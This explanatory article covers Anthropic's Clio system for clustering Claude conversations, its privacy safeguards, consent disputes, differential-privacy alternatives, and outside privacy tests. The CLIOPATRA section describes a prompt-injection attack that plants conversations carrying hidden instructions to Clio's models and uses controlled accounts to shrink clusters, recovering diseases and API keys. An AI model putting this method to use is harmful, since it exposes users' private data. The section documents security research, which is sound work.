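# Clio, Anthropic's study of how people use Claude: its reception and its critics

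## What Clio is and how it was received in December 2024

Clio is a system that the AI company Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude. Claude summarises large numbers of users' conversations, and Clio sorts the summaries into groups, so that Anthropic's staff can look at patterns of use without reading the chats. The name stands for "Claude insights and observations". Anthropic announced the system on 12 December 2024 with a research paper whose joint first authors are Alex Tamkin and Miles McCain. It renamed the system Anthropic Insights in August 2026. The first press coverage was brief and mostly friendly. Later disputes have been about users' consent, the strength of the privacy protection, and outsiders' access to the data that AI companies hold.

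A company that runs a chatbot has a record of what people ask it, but the public sees very little of that record. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) gave four reasons in *Clio*. The chats contain private and business information. People who review them by hand may have to read distressing material. Competitors could learn from anything a company publishes. And with millions of messages a day, no team could read more than a small fraction. Outside researchers could use public collections such as WildChat, which has about a million conversations that its makers gathered by offering free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, or LMSYS-Chat-1M, which came from a website for comparing models. Neither looks much like Claude's traffic. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both, they found WildChat full of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and LMSYS-Chat-1M full of attempts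 to test what a model would do.

### From a conversation to a cluster

In an invented example, a woman who runs a two-person bicycle repair shop in a small town asks Claude to help her answer an angry online review. She pastes in the review, which names her shop and the customer, and after two drafts she has a reply she likes.

If her conversation falls into Clio's random sample, Clio first records several facets of it, which are attributes such as its topic, language and number of turns. Ordinary code counts the turns, and Claude 3 Haiku (a small, cheap model of the time) supplies the other facets by answering set questions about the chat, such as what the user's overall request was. It is told to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names, places, phone numbers and all other proper nouns. This is the first of the four privacy steps. For the bicycle shop, the answer might be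 that the user wanted a polite reply to a negative review of a repair business.

Clio then groups the summaries by meaning. A publicly available language model, all-mpnet-base-v2, turns each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm treats each embedding as a point and divides the points into k groups. It places k centres among the points, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The value of k grows with the sample and can reach many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because someone running many fake accounts could use them to work out how much traffic would be too little to form its own group. Anthropic's announcement, *Clio* (2024), describes the whole process as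 "powered entirely by Claude", which is not quite right, since Claude does neither the embedding nor the k-means grouping.

The shop owner's summary is now in a cluster with those of café owners, landlords and hairdressers who also wanted help with bad reviews. Clio's second privacy step discards any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Counting accounts matters because one person might have the same kind of chat fifty times, and a cluster of those chats would describe only that person.

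Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, then writes a title of at most ten words and a two-sentence description for each surviving cluster. It is given 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, to help it name what sets the group apart. The third privacy step is an instruction to leave private information out of these texts too. The prompt template in the paper's appendix doesn't include this instruction, though it has a slot for further requirements. The shop owner's cluster might get the title "Draft replies to negative customer reviews".

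In the fourth privacy step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores each title and description from 1 to 5, and Clio removes the clusters that contain private information. A score of 1 means the text could identify an individual, and a 2 means it could identify a particular company, school or community. A 3 means it might narrow the field to a few thousand people, which Tamkin and colleagues counted as acceptable. A 5 means it contains no identifying detail. "Draft replies to negative customer reviews" would score 5, but adding the shop's name would lower the score to 2. The scale measures how easily a text could identify someone, regardless of how sensitive the subject is, so a conversation about severe suicidal thoughts gets a 5 in one of the prompt's worked examples.

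A large run produces thousands of clusters, too many to browse, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. Clio splits the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude then merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the category that fits it best, and renames each category to reflect the clusters assigned to it. The process repeats until the top level is small enough. With L levels, each level has (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1)) times as many clusters as the level below it, where n_base and n_top are the numbers of clusters at the bottom and the top. For 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 at the top and three levels, the ratio is the square root of 1/100, or one tenth, so the middle level has 100 clusters.

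Analysts can explore the result as a tree or a map and colour it by another facet, such as the share of conversations in Spanish. The bicycle shop now appears only as one of the conversations counted beside a title.

Tamkin and colleagues offered no mathematical guarantee that this protects everyone. They wrote that differential privacy, which formally limits how much one person's data can change what is published, is hard to apply to free-text descriptions. Instead, they used several imperfect safeguards in sequence and measured what private information still got through.

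### Who built it, and what they reported

The paper has 21 authors, all at Anthropic. Tamkin proposed the idea, led the project and built the first working version with Deep Ganguli. McCain built the scalable system that produced the paper's results, ran most of the experiments and led the talks with civil society organisations, which the paper does not name. Those talks prompted the team to expand its tests across languages and explain the privacy steps more clearly. They also touched on government access to the data. A later profile of Anthropic's societal impacts team, *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, describes McCain and Tamkin working with the company's safeguards staff to look for misuse of Claude.

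For the main study, the team ran Clio on one million conversations from the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai between 17 and 24 October 2024, excluding business customers. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%. Writing, research and education each made up between 6 and 10%. The team also found thousands of small clusters, including dream interpretation, crossword hints and running Dungeons & Dragons games. A separate run on about 2.3 million conversations compared languages and found that elder care was a more common subject in Japanese and Chinese than in other languages.

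How much to trust such figures depends on how accurately Clio sorts conversations. In the team's best-known test, it was 94% accurate. For the test, Claude wrote 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 subjects the team had chosen. Clio summarised and clustered the chats without knowing the subjects. The team then gave it the list of subjects, and it assigned each cluster to one. Random guessing would have been 5% accurate. Accuracy was similar across languages, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English.

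Real use is harder because nobody supplies the top categories in advance. When Clio had to create its own, the team checked the results by eye and found them mostly sensible, with some odd groupings, such as many of the geopolitics chats landing in a category about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. Accuracy also fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 artificial chats about topics like drug manufacture and extremism. Tamkin and colleagues attributed this partly to Claude's evasiveness with such material, which they thought had also lowered the quality of the test chats.

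Artificial chats are probably tidier than real ones, so the manual checks matter too. Staff compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The most common error was omitting one or two topics from a long conversation that covered several. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster did not clearly belong there.

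Anthropic's case relies most on the privacy result, which has weaker evidence behind it. The team had an automated auditor score the data at successive stages. About 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2, meaning that they contained private information. The share fell to about 1.5% after the first summaries, and no finished cluster description scored 3 or below. The paper gives the sample as 5,000 conversations, but its table of experimental runs lists 25,000 for the privacy tests.

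Either way, the finding is about clusters, and 5,000 conversations make far fewer than 5,000 clusters. The paper does not give the number, but if an average cluster held 100 conversations, as the team assumed when it estimated costs, there were about 50 (250 with the larger sample). Finding no leak among 50 clusters cannot rule out a true rate of a few per cent. The auditor is also the same prompted model that performs Clio's fourth privacy step, so a kind of leak that it fails to recognise would pass both the filter and the test. The team checked the auditor separately on 1,237 examples, about half of which contained invented private details, and it classified 98% correctly. That is good evidence that it catches the kinds of detail the team thought to plant. Outside researchers later tried their own attacks.

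The team estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, including $45 for the first summaries. At that rate, the million-conversation study would have cost about $490, so computing costs can't be what keeps other companies from doing the same.

In the paper's most retold example, from late September 2024, Clio showed a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and removed them. For enforcement work like this, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster size or the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to accounts.

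Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, the automated filters that flag harmful chats. In a sample of 500,000 conversations, the team compared how often the filters flagged each cluster with how concerning Claude judged it. The two measures correlated fairly well (0.71). Where they differed, the filters often flagged job seekers' CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

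### The first reactions

The spam network dominated the coverage. Casey Newton reported on it in his technology newsletter, Platformer, on 13 December. He also explained the clustering and privacy steps in plain language, gave the first usage figures, and said Clio had been in development for about six months. What he and everyone who repeated the story knew about the spam accounts can only have come from Anthropic. The next day, the blogger onut quoted Newton at length in *Clio* (2024), including his remark that the spammers "might have gotten away with it" had Clio not spotted them. The blogger admired Clio and thought it close to a conscience, because it lets Claude's makers see what Claude has been doing and correct it.

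Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024), published on 17 December, treated Clio almost entirely as a security tool. It contrasted Clio with the usual method, in which a safety team decides beforehand which keywords or schemes to look for. Clio starts from the traffic and shows what it contains, and Anthropic said it had found abuse that the older method missed. The article cited only Anthropic, and said that Clio anonymises and aggregates all the data it takes in, without mentioning that enforcement works differently. *AI Observability Gets Real* (2024), from Business of Tech, a trade newsletter for IT service firms, retold the spam story the same day and called Clio a "blueprint for safer AI" in its headline.

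Other writers were more interested in what people do with Claude. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, The Batch, reported in *What LLM Users Want* that "most people" used the model for software development. The paper does not support that, since app development made up 10.4% of conversations, and adding the separate categories for cloud infrastructure, AI and machine learning, and data analysis brings the total to only about 24%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more accurate in *AI #95*, where he called most of the use "highly practical" and pointed to the long tail of small clusters. About 39% of the conversations fall outside the ten largest categories. Mowshowitz took the privacy protection as given.

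The programmer Simon Willison discussed the design in *Clio* (2024), a blog post from the day of the announcement. He picked out a passage from a 47-minute video in which Ganguli, McCain, Tamkin and their colleague Esin Durmus explained something the announcement had left vague. Anthropic's researchers look for clusters of conversations in which Claude often refuses to help. If the requests turn out to be harmless, the company hires people to write new training examples on those topics, and generates more by machine, so that later versions of Claude refuse less. What users talk about can therefore influence how Anthropic trains Claude, although the researchers stressed in the video that the conversations themselves do not go into the training. Willison called the passage an "interesting hint" about how Anthropic directs its human annotators, and did not object to the practice.

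Willison also wrote that the goal was for every cluster to include conversations from at least 1,000 users. That number isn't in the paper, and it's hard to reconcile with the cost estimate, which assumes clusters of 100 conversations. Perhaps the figure applied to particular runs.

Few named critics objected to Clio in these weeks. Newton was one. According to Best of AI's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* (2024), a short summary of the Platformer article, he worried about privacy and about other companies using similar technology to analyse their customers' behaviour. The second worry is more about imitators than about Clio, but it has some force because Anthropic published the method hoping that others would adopt it.

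The paper itself contained the most detailed list of objections published that December. Tamkin and colleagues warned that the privacy steps might fail together, since if one step misses a detail, the next could miss it for the same reason. They also raised concerns about group privacy, because a cluster that identifies no individual can still reveal something sensitive about a community. They accepted that someone could misuse such a system for surveillance, and that some users might find its existence invasive and trust AI assistants less. They responded to the last concern by being open about what Clio does. Neither Axios nor Willison discussed any of these risks, or asked whether the people whose conversations Clio had analysed knew about it.

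## Consent and the use of private conversations

The bicycle shop owner accepted Anthropic's terms when she opened her account. Nobody asked her afterwards whether her conversation about the bad review could go into a study. Anthropic maintains that it did not need to ask, because its privacy policy already covered this kind of research.

Tamkin and colleagues explain in a footnote that Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to analyse "aggregated and anonymized interactions" to understand patterns. Before announcing Clio, Anthropic had already reserved the right, in an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, to use aggregated or de-identified data for research and to study user behaviour. The 2024 study also left out business customers, and Anthropic chose to publish a long account of the system. The company adds on a help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting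 user data?*, that its employees have no access to raw conversations in research use and that Clio never analyses a specific person's behaviour.

Anthropic's approach can also be defended on practical grounds. If it asked a million people for permission, it could study only those who agreed, and they might be as unrepresentative as WildChat's users. And if the privacy steps work, it is hard to see how a shop owner is harmed by being one of several hundred people whose conversations are grouped under the title "Draft replies to negative customer reviews".

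### What users agreed to

The phrase "aggregated and anonymized" describes only Clio's output. The prompt for the first summary contains the full transcript, including any names. Anthropic therefore processes personal data before anonymizing it, and it needs a legal ground for that step as well.

Anthropic mostly relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent as its legal basis for using conversations in research other than model training. European data protection law lets a company process personal data on this basis without asking, provided that people's own interests don't override the company's purpose. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect that February, gives this basis and lists users' inputs and outputs among the data the company may use for such research. Anthropic had already counted research and development among its legitimate interests in the June 2024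 version, before the Clio study. Canada is an exception, since Anthropic uses a supplement to the 2025 policy to ask users there to consent to the whole document at once. Elsewhere, Anthropic gives notice in general terms, and people decide whether to use Claude.

How much this matters depends on whether a reading by a machine is an intrusion. Claude had already read the shop owner's conversation in order to answer it, and no human learns anything about her from a second reading. That is a good answer to concerns about harm but a weaker one to concerns about consent, because she pasted in the review to get a reply written, and the second reading serves a purpose she may never have heard of. Her customer, whose name was in the review, may not use Claude at all. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Model Training Notice* that its services may incidentally process the personal data of people who are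 not registered users. It also describes a right to object where local law provides one, but the customer would first have to find out about the conversation.

The assurance that no person reads the chats also needs a qualification. Anthropic staff read about a hundred ordinary conversations to support the company's claim that Clio makes such reading unnecessary. Tamkin and colleagues had the staff compare 200 real conversations with their summaries, and half of those conversations were a random sample from Claude.ai, drawn whether or not a safety filter had flagged them. The raters saw no account details, and it is hard to think of another way to check whether summaries of real chats are accurate.

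The exclusion of business customers and the public disclosure of Clio also support Anthropic's case less than they first appear to. Tamkin and colleagues said they excluded business customers because they were interested in individual use, and the exclusion protects nobody whose chats were in the sample. The main sample dates from October 2024, but Anthropic didn't announce Clio until December, so users in the sample could have known about the policy but not about Clio.

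The help page mentions no way for users to opt out of Clio. Under the 2025 policy, people in places that grant a right to object can email Anthropic, which must then stop unless it shows "compelling legitimate grounds". Anyone can delete a conversation, and Anthropic removes it from its back-end systems within 30 days, but Clio may have sampled it by then. Neither option is much like the switch that Anthropic provides in the account settings for model training. A switch for research would bias the samples somewhat, though probably not much if few people used it. Anthropic could justify a stricter rule for training on the grounds that a model may reproduce what it learned from, a risk that aggregation doesn't carry, but that isn't a reason to offer no choice about research.

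Anthropic does ask people for consent to each study in another programme, Anthropic Interviewer, a survey tool in which Claude interviews users who have chosen to take part. Anthropic says it shares their de-identified responses according to choices they make during each session, and tells them it may combine their answers with summaries of their Claude use. The comparison is not entirely fair to Clio, because interviews need willing participants in any case. But people can reasonably care what a study is about. One of the 2026 studies, by a group at the University of Oxford, examined how people feel while they use Claude. Someone who is happy for Anthropic to count them as an app developer might have declined to be included in that study.

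### Why the assurance stops at research

The assurances on Anthropic's help page cover only research and aggregate product analysis. In a separate paragraph at the end, the company says that it uses "a different version of Clio" to improve its safety systems, and that staff can link that version's results to individual accounts.

The safety settings remove most of the protections behind that assurance. With no minimum cluster size, a cluster can describe one person's chats. Without the final privacy check, its description can contain private details. Authorised members of the Trust and Safety team can then read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. These changes help Anthropic find and remove spam networks, which may consist of only a handful of accounts. But the audit that found no private information in finished clusters tested the research settings, so it is not evidence about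 safety use. The exclusion of business customers does not carry over to safety runs either. Tamkin and colleagues reported that these runs include some traffic from Anthropic's API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products, though organisations with agreements that Anthropic will not retain their data are exempt.

A safety run can cover a wide range of conversations. In the months before the 2024 US election, Claude screened conversations for any that related to US politics, voting, democratic participation or the election, "even if only loosely". Clio grouped the matches, and the Trust and Safety team looked through the clusters. Many were harmless, such as requests to explain the American political system. Others led staff to run Clio again, read some chats and remove accounts. Most of the activity Anthropic removed was general campaign work, such as drafting campaign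 material, which its rules prohibit. The sample could have included a student who asked how primaries work, and the settings let authorised staff trace the results to an account.

Research can also lead to enforcement. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes it as standard practice to pass aggregated data to the company's Safeguards team when a research run turns up violations. The data doesn't name accounts, but it shows the team where to look, and the team can then use the version of Clio that traces results to accounts.

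### The risks the paper concedes

Tamkin and colleagues answered each of the risks they raised, some more successfully than others. One of their better answers concerns false positives. Because someone who has done nothing wrong may land in a suspicious cluster, Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on clusters alone. Tamkin and colleagues also cited their accuracy tests across languages, which check that Clio does not work much worse for some users than for others.

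The Clio team cited several safeguards against misuse that would threaten civil liberties, including access controls, limits on how long Anthropic keeps data, and a design that collects summaries instead of full conversations where possible. They added that Clio did not support analysis by geography. This would stop an insider from using Clio to map who discusses protests in a particular city. But Clio records the language of each conversation, and for Georgian or Armenian, two of the languages in the team's tests, an insider could infer a good deal about who is writing from the language alone.

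Comparing usage across languages can also threaten group privacy. The published comparisons were innocuous, but the same method could show that speakers of a minority language ask unusually often about hiding debts or avoiding the police. Publicizing that finding might harm every speaker, even though no individual would be identifiable. Tamkin and colleagues responded with regular audits and a plan to use newer Claude models for the privacy steps. Those measures address leaks of personal details, but a cluster can harm a group without leaking any. Consent wouldn't solve the problem either, because one speaker's refusal would hardly change the finding about the rest.

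Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) treats a pattern in a large population as a legitimate research result, and as a privacy harm only when the group is so small that membership exposes people. It leaves other group concerns to "study design and approval". In the 2026 trial, Anthropic's own legal and privacy teams gave the final approval. Any study of how people use Claude describes groups, so some such distinction is unavoidable. The weakness is that the people described have no part in the decision.

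Tamkin and colleagues responded to the worry that users would find Clio invasive by saying they would be "radically transparent" about the system, publish findings of public value even at some commercial cost, and respond to users' concerns. Government access to data had also come up in their talks with civil society groups, but they wrote only of "important considerations" and did not say what these were or whether Anthropic changed anything as a result.

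More detail would have been useful, because Anthropic discloses data to governments in some circumstances. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, has compared the policies of January and July 2026. Under the July text, Anthropic may share personal data with authorities when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary, for instance to comply with the law, prevent serious harm or address illegal activity. The clause covers all personal data and does not single out Clio. An investigator would learn little about any one person from research clusters. But safety results group conversations by subject and can be traced to accounts, which could make it easier to answer a demand to identify everyone who had discussed a given topic. Tamkin and colleagues did not report any such demand.

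### The policy change of August 2025

When Clio appeared, Anthropic was known for not training on users' chats. Three days before the release, Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that by default the company would not train its models on information from consumers or businesses. The exceptions were chats that safety systems had flagged, material that users had reported to Anthropic (for example, as feedback), and cases where users had opted in.

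On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on the chats and coding sessions of Free, Pro and Max users unless they opted out, reversing the earlier arrangement for consumers. If users allowed training, it would keep their data for five years. The change did not affect business customers. Anthropic's change log, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, gives the starting date as 28 September, later moved to 8 October, and describes the new rule as applying "if you choose to allow us to".

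Writing for Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes in companies' terms, Wheeler (2025) noted in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* that flagged chats and reported material could still be used for training after a user opted out. Palmer, in *Anthropic's privacy pivot*, called the change a "stunning reversal" and objected that businesses kept their protection while consumers became training data. Connie Loizos of TechCrunch was sceptical of Anthropic's explanation that users would be helping to make the models safer and more capable. She wrote in *Anthropic users face a new choice* that the full truth was "probably a little less selfless".

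Researchers at Stanford University compared the privacy policies of six leading American AI companies and found that all six feed users' inputs back into their models, some without letting people opt out. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* also reports their concerns about long retention periods, training on children's data and a general lack of transparency. Jennifer King, the lead author, thought users should worry about their privacy, and the article advises them to opt out wherever they can. It also calls Anthropic's change "quiet", which is a little unfair because Wheeler recorded that the company emailed users about it.

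The Stanford study and the Open Terms Archive memo both concern training, not Clio, which needs no permission to train because it only summarises and counts chats. Reading them as criticism of Clio confuses two uses of the same chats. Someone who switches off training may make a similar mistake and believe that Anthropic has stopped analysing their conversations altogether.

The change affected how Anthropic presents Clio. In a June 2025 copy of the web page announcing Clio, the paragraph that introduces the privacy problem says that "our Claude models are not trained on user conversations by default". By August 2026 Anthropic had removed that clause, leaving only the second half of the sentence, about taking the protection of users' data very seriously. A notice at the top of the page, dated 28 August 2025 and headed "Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy", does not mention the deletion. Anthropic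 could hardly have left a false statement in place, and the rest of the text is almost unchanged. But the page is still dated December 2024, and anyone reading it now would not learn that the default against training was once part of the case for trusting Clio. The paper still has the original promise in a footnote.

### The samples of 2026

In the 2026 trial of outside access, Anthropic ran Clio on about 250,000 conversations from April and May for each of three research groups. Groups at Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

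The policy became more explicit about such work shortly afterwards. ConductAtlas' comparison shows that the version in force from 8 July 2026 added research on "the societal impacts of AI" to the stated purposes, along with a clause on publishing aggregated findings about how people use the services. The new wording was in place when the results came out in August, but when the users wrote their messages, the policy contained only a vaguer permission to "conduct research".

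Anthropic states one condition about consent in the appendix, which is that the Claude Code conversations came from consumers "who had opted in" to letting the company use their data to improve its models. It is unclear whether this means only people who actively agreed or also everyone who had left the setting on, because under the policy of the time Anthropic could train on people's data unless they opted out. Either way, the permission was for improving models, which does not obviously cover a study of programmers' productivity by an outside group.

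The appendix gives no such condition for the two Claude.ai samples, which total about half a million conversations, and describes them only as coming from Free, Pro and Max users. Anthropic may have applied the same filter and mentioned it only once. If it did not, the samples probably included people who had switched off training, and that choice had no effect on whether Clio analysed their chats.

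## Outside tests of Clio's privacy protection

Anthropic doesn't ask people before Clio analyses their conversations, so it matters a lot whether anyone can trace the results back to them. Tamkin and colleagues tested their safeguards against this but offered no formal guarantee. Two outside tests have since given results that seem to conflict, though they assumed very different attackers. An attack on a copy of Clio recovered people's illnesses, while an audit of real results from Claude users identified nobody.

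### What a formal guarantee would add

Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ by a single record. One might be a sample that includes the bicycle shop owner's conversation, and the other the same sample without it. A system M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The system adds random noise before publishing anything, so each possible result has a probability. Leaving aside δ, a tiny allowance for failure, an ε of 0.1 means that including the shop owner's conversation can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. Someone reading the results would learn almost nothing about whether she was in the sample. The guarantee holds whatever the other conversations contain, even if an attacker wrote all of them.

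*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google Research, 2025) describes a system that gives such a guarantee for free-text descriptions by keeping the conversations away from the model that writes the descriptions. The system, also called Urania, starts much as Clio does, by summarising conversations and turning the summaries into embeddings. It then adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and again when it counts each cluster's members, and drops clusters whose noisy count is too low. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and gives only the top keywords to the model that writes the description.

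A single conversation can therefore change at most five keyword counts, each by one, and the noise is large enough to mask that change. Unlike Clio's protection, this guarantee would hold even if the models followed none of their privacy instructions.

The noise also makes the results much less useful. Anthropic had not released Clio's code, so Liu and colleagues built a simplified version and ran it and Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M. They measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's results. The total ε below is the sum of the amounts they allotted to each part of Urania.

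| Total ε | Largest change in likelihood (e^ε) | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | Unlimited | 91% |
| 17 | About 24 million times | 72% |
| 14 | About 1.2 million times | 46% |
| 8 | About 3,000 times | 27% |
| 5 | About 148 times | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300 between the loosest and strictest of the settings that added noise. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared, but noise generally hides small groups first, and finding small groups is much of Clio's purpose. The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the chat under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

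A language model comparing the two systems' descriptions rated Urania's better 62 to 70% of the time. That is not very reassuring, because both systems' descriptions averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored them separately. Liu and colleagues suspected that human judges would notice the loss of detail more than the model did.

Liu and colleagues also tested for leaks in 200 runs, each using 100 artificial conversations. In half of the runs, one of the conversations was a sensitive medical chat. A simple detector predicted from the published descriptions whether that chat had been included. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, it scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania. They called the difference clear, but with 200 runs a gap that small could easily be chance. The proof is a better argument for Urania, but it covers only one conversation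 at a time, so someone with ten conversations in the sample gets a much weaker guarantee.

Newer methods may lose less information. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, had a model answer factual questions about WildChat using only each system's published results. The model got 6 to 7% right using Urania's results and 53 to 63% using SHIP's. Both systems are differentially private. But SHIP organises its results around questions that the analyst supplies in advance, and the test consisted of such questions. Clio is meant to show analysts things they hadn't thought to ask about, like the spam network of 2024. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not measure such discoveries.

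Google has found Urania good enough for at least some of its own research, since *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes using it to study how people generate and edit images.

### The CLIOPATRA attack

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried to extract private information from a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. They work at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google Research, and their paper is due to appear at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Kairouz is also an author of Urania and SHIP, two alternatives to Clio, so the team is not neutral about them, but that doesn't invalidate the attack.

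For each trial, the researchers added one artificial medical chat to 1,000 chats from WildChat. Typically, the user in the artificial chat asked for advice about a relative and gave the patient's age, gender, symptoms and medical history. An adversary then tried to name the disease in the patient's history. It knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible diseases. It could read the published cluster descriptions and add conversations from accounts it controlled. These conversations contained hidden instructions for the models inside Clio, a technique known as prompt injection.

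The attack also exploits a weakness in minimum cluster sizes, which is that Clio counts accounts and can't determine how many people are behind them. A minimum of 50 accounts is meant to ensure that a reader who knows the shop owner is in a cluster can't tell which of 50 people a detail describes. If one party controls 49 of the accounts, the cluster still meets the minimum with only one other person in it. That party knows what its own accounts wrote, so any other detail in the description must have come from that person.

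The attack is best known for recovering the medical history in up to 65% of cases with nearly 100% precision. It achieved this against a copy of Clio running on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The adversary, which could decline to answer when it found nothing, named a disease for 65 of the 100 medical chats and was wrong about one.

When the copy of Clio ran on Claude models, as Clio itself does, the adversary named a disease for 17 of the 100 patients and was right every time. This is the more relevant result, although the copy used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the cluster descriptions because Anthropic had retired the original. It used the same small model as Clio for the first summaries. If the adversary had to answer every time and guessed when it found nothing, it was right in 34% of cases. Guessing from the patient's known details alone was right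 in 22%.

Annamalai and colleagues then made the dataset larger and gave the adversary five symptoms instead of one. With more chats in the dataset, the planted chats fell in the target's cluster less often.

| Chats in the dataset | Targets whose disease the adversary named (Claude models) |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

At 100,000 chats, the attack's answers were still all correct, but they covered only two of the 100 targets. Anthropic's samples in the 2026 trial were larger still. Annamalai and colleagues argue that exposing even a handful of people is a serious breach, and by the usual standards of privacy research they are right. But the result doesn't support the idea that an attacker could read most Claude users' medical histories, which the 65% figure alone might suggest.

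These larger tests assumed that the adversary knew the minimum cluster size. An adversary without that knowledge could plant far more conversations than needed, but this would make the target's summary less likely to be read, because the model that describes a cluster reads only a sample of its summaries. With 1,000 planted conversations in a dataset of 100,000, the target landed in the right cluster 9% of the time, and its summary then had about a 5% chance of being among the 50 that the model read. At those rates, the attack would expose fewer than one target in 200.

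Clio's first summary is meant to omit proper nouns, and a disease or an age isn't one. In the Claude version, that summary contained the disease in 49% of cases and the patient's age in 22%. One could object that Clio was never told to hide diseases, but Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic promises privacy in much broader terms. They also attacked 100 chats containing API keys, the secret codes that programs use to access online services, and recovered 56 of the keys. Those chats had asked the assistant to keep the key exactly as written, which probably made the first summary more likely to include it.

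Clio's final privacy check did not stop the attack. Annamalai and colleagues ran the check on 163 descriptions, across the four model families, from which the adversary had extracted a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the top score of 5. "A man of 47 with lung cancer" could be any of thousands of people, but an attacker who already knows which man he is looking for needs only the diagnosis. Anthropic's 2024 evaluation used the same kind of check, so it would have missed this too.

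The team also attacked a simplified version of Urania. With Claude models, the adversary answered correctly 100% of the time against Clio, but only 48% of the time against the simplified Urania at an ε of 25 and 65% at an ε of 50. An ε of 25 allows likelihoods to change by a factor of about 72 billion, so the formal guarantee gave almost no protection at that setting. The protection came from the noise itself, which sometimes put the wrong disease in a description. A stricter setting should protect people better, but with the loss of detail that Liu and colleagues measured.

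The attack shows that all the privacy steps can fail together, as Tamkin and colleagues had warned. Annamalai and colleagues used artificial patients for ethical reasons and did not use the live system, so the experiment can't show how often the attack would work on real Claude traffic.

### The audit by Imperial College London

Anthropic commissioned an outside audit because it hopes to give more researchers access to Clio's results. It gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the clusters it was about to publish from the 2026 trial, along with a threat model, which defines who the system must protect against and what counts as a breach. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more. According to Anthropic, they did not re-identify anyone and found no violation of the threat model.

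Anthropic has since updated its threat model for published data. The published version assumes an attacker who knows Clio's methods in full, has the most capable AI models available and can use any publicly available information. An attack succeeds if it links a person or small group to their use of Claude, reveals something sensitive about them, or exposes an organisation's private plans. Anthropic considers it much worse for an attacker to identify twenty people who might have asked about ending a relationship than twenty who might like swimming.

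The auditors linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since the link did not identify a particular person or organisation. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially, make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases, and run the auditors' linking method on future releases.

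Another of Anthropic's examples shows that a number Clio hides can sometimes be worked out by subtraction. Suppose a researcher has Claude rate the user's frustration in each conversation as low, medium or high. In a cluster of 100 conversations, 70% are rated low and 29% medium. Clio suppresses the count for "high" because it is below the minimum, but the other two ratings account for 99 conversations, so exactly one was rated high. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a harm in itself, because nothing shows whose conversation it was. That is reasonable when the other 99 belong to strangers. But if one party wrote all 99, it could probably work out how Claude had rated them and so learn the rating of the last one. Larger clusters make the subtraction harder if the percentages are rounded. In a cluster of 1,000, a percentage rounded to a whole number could be off by as many as five conversations.

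The audit is good evidence that a capable outsider can't easily find people in these particular results. However, Anthropic's staff had reviewed every cluster by hand before the release, so the audit didn't test Clio alone. The auditors also worked only with finished clusters, so they couldn't plant anything in the input.

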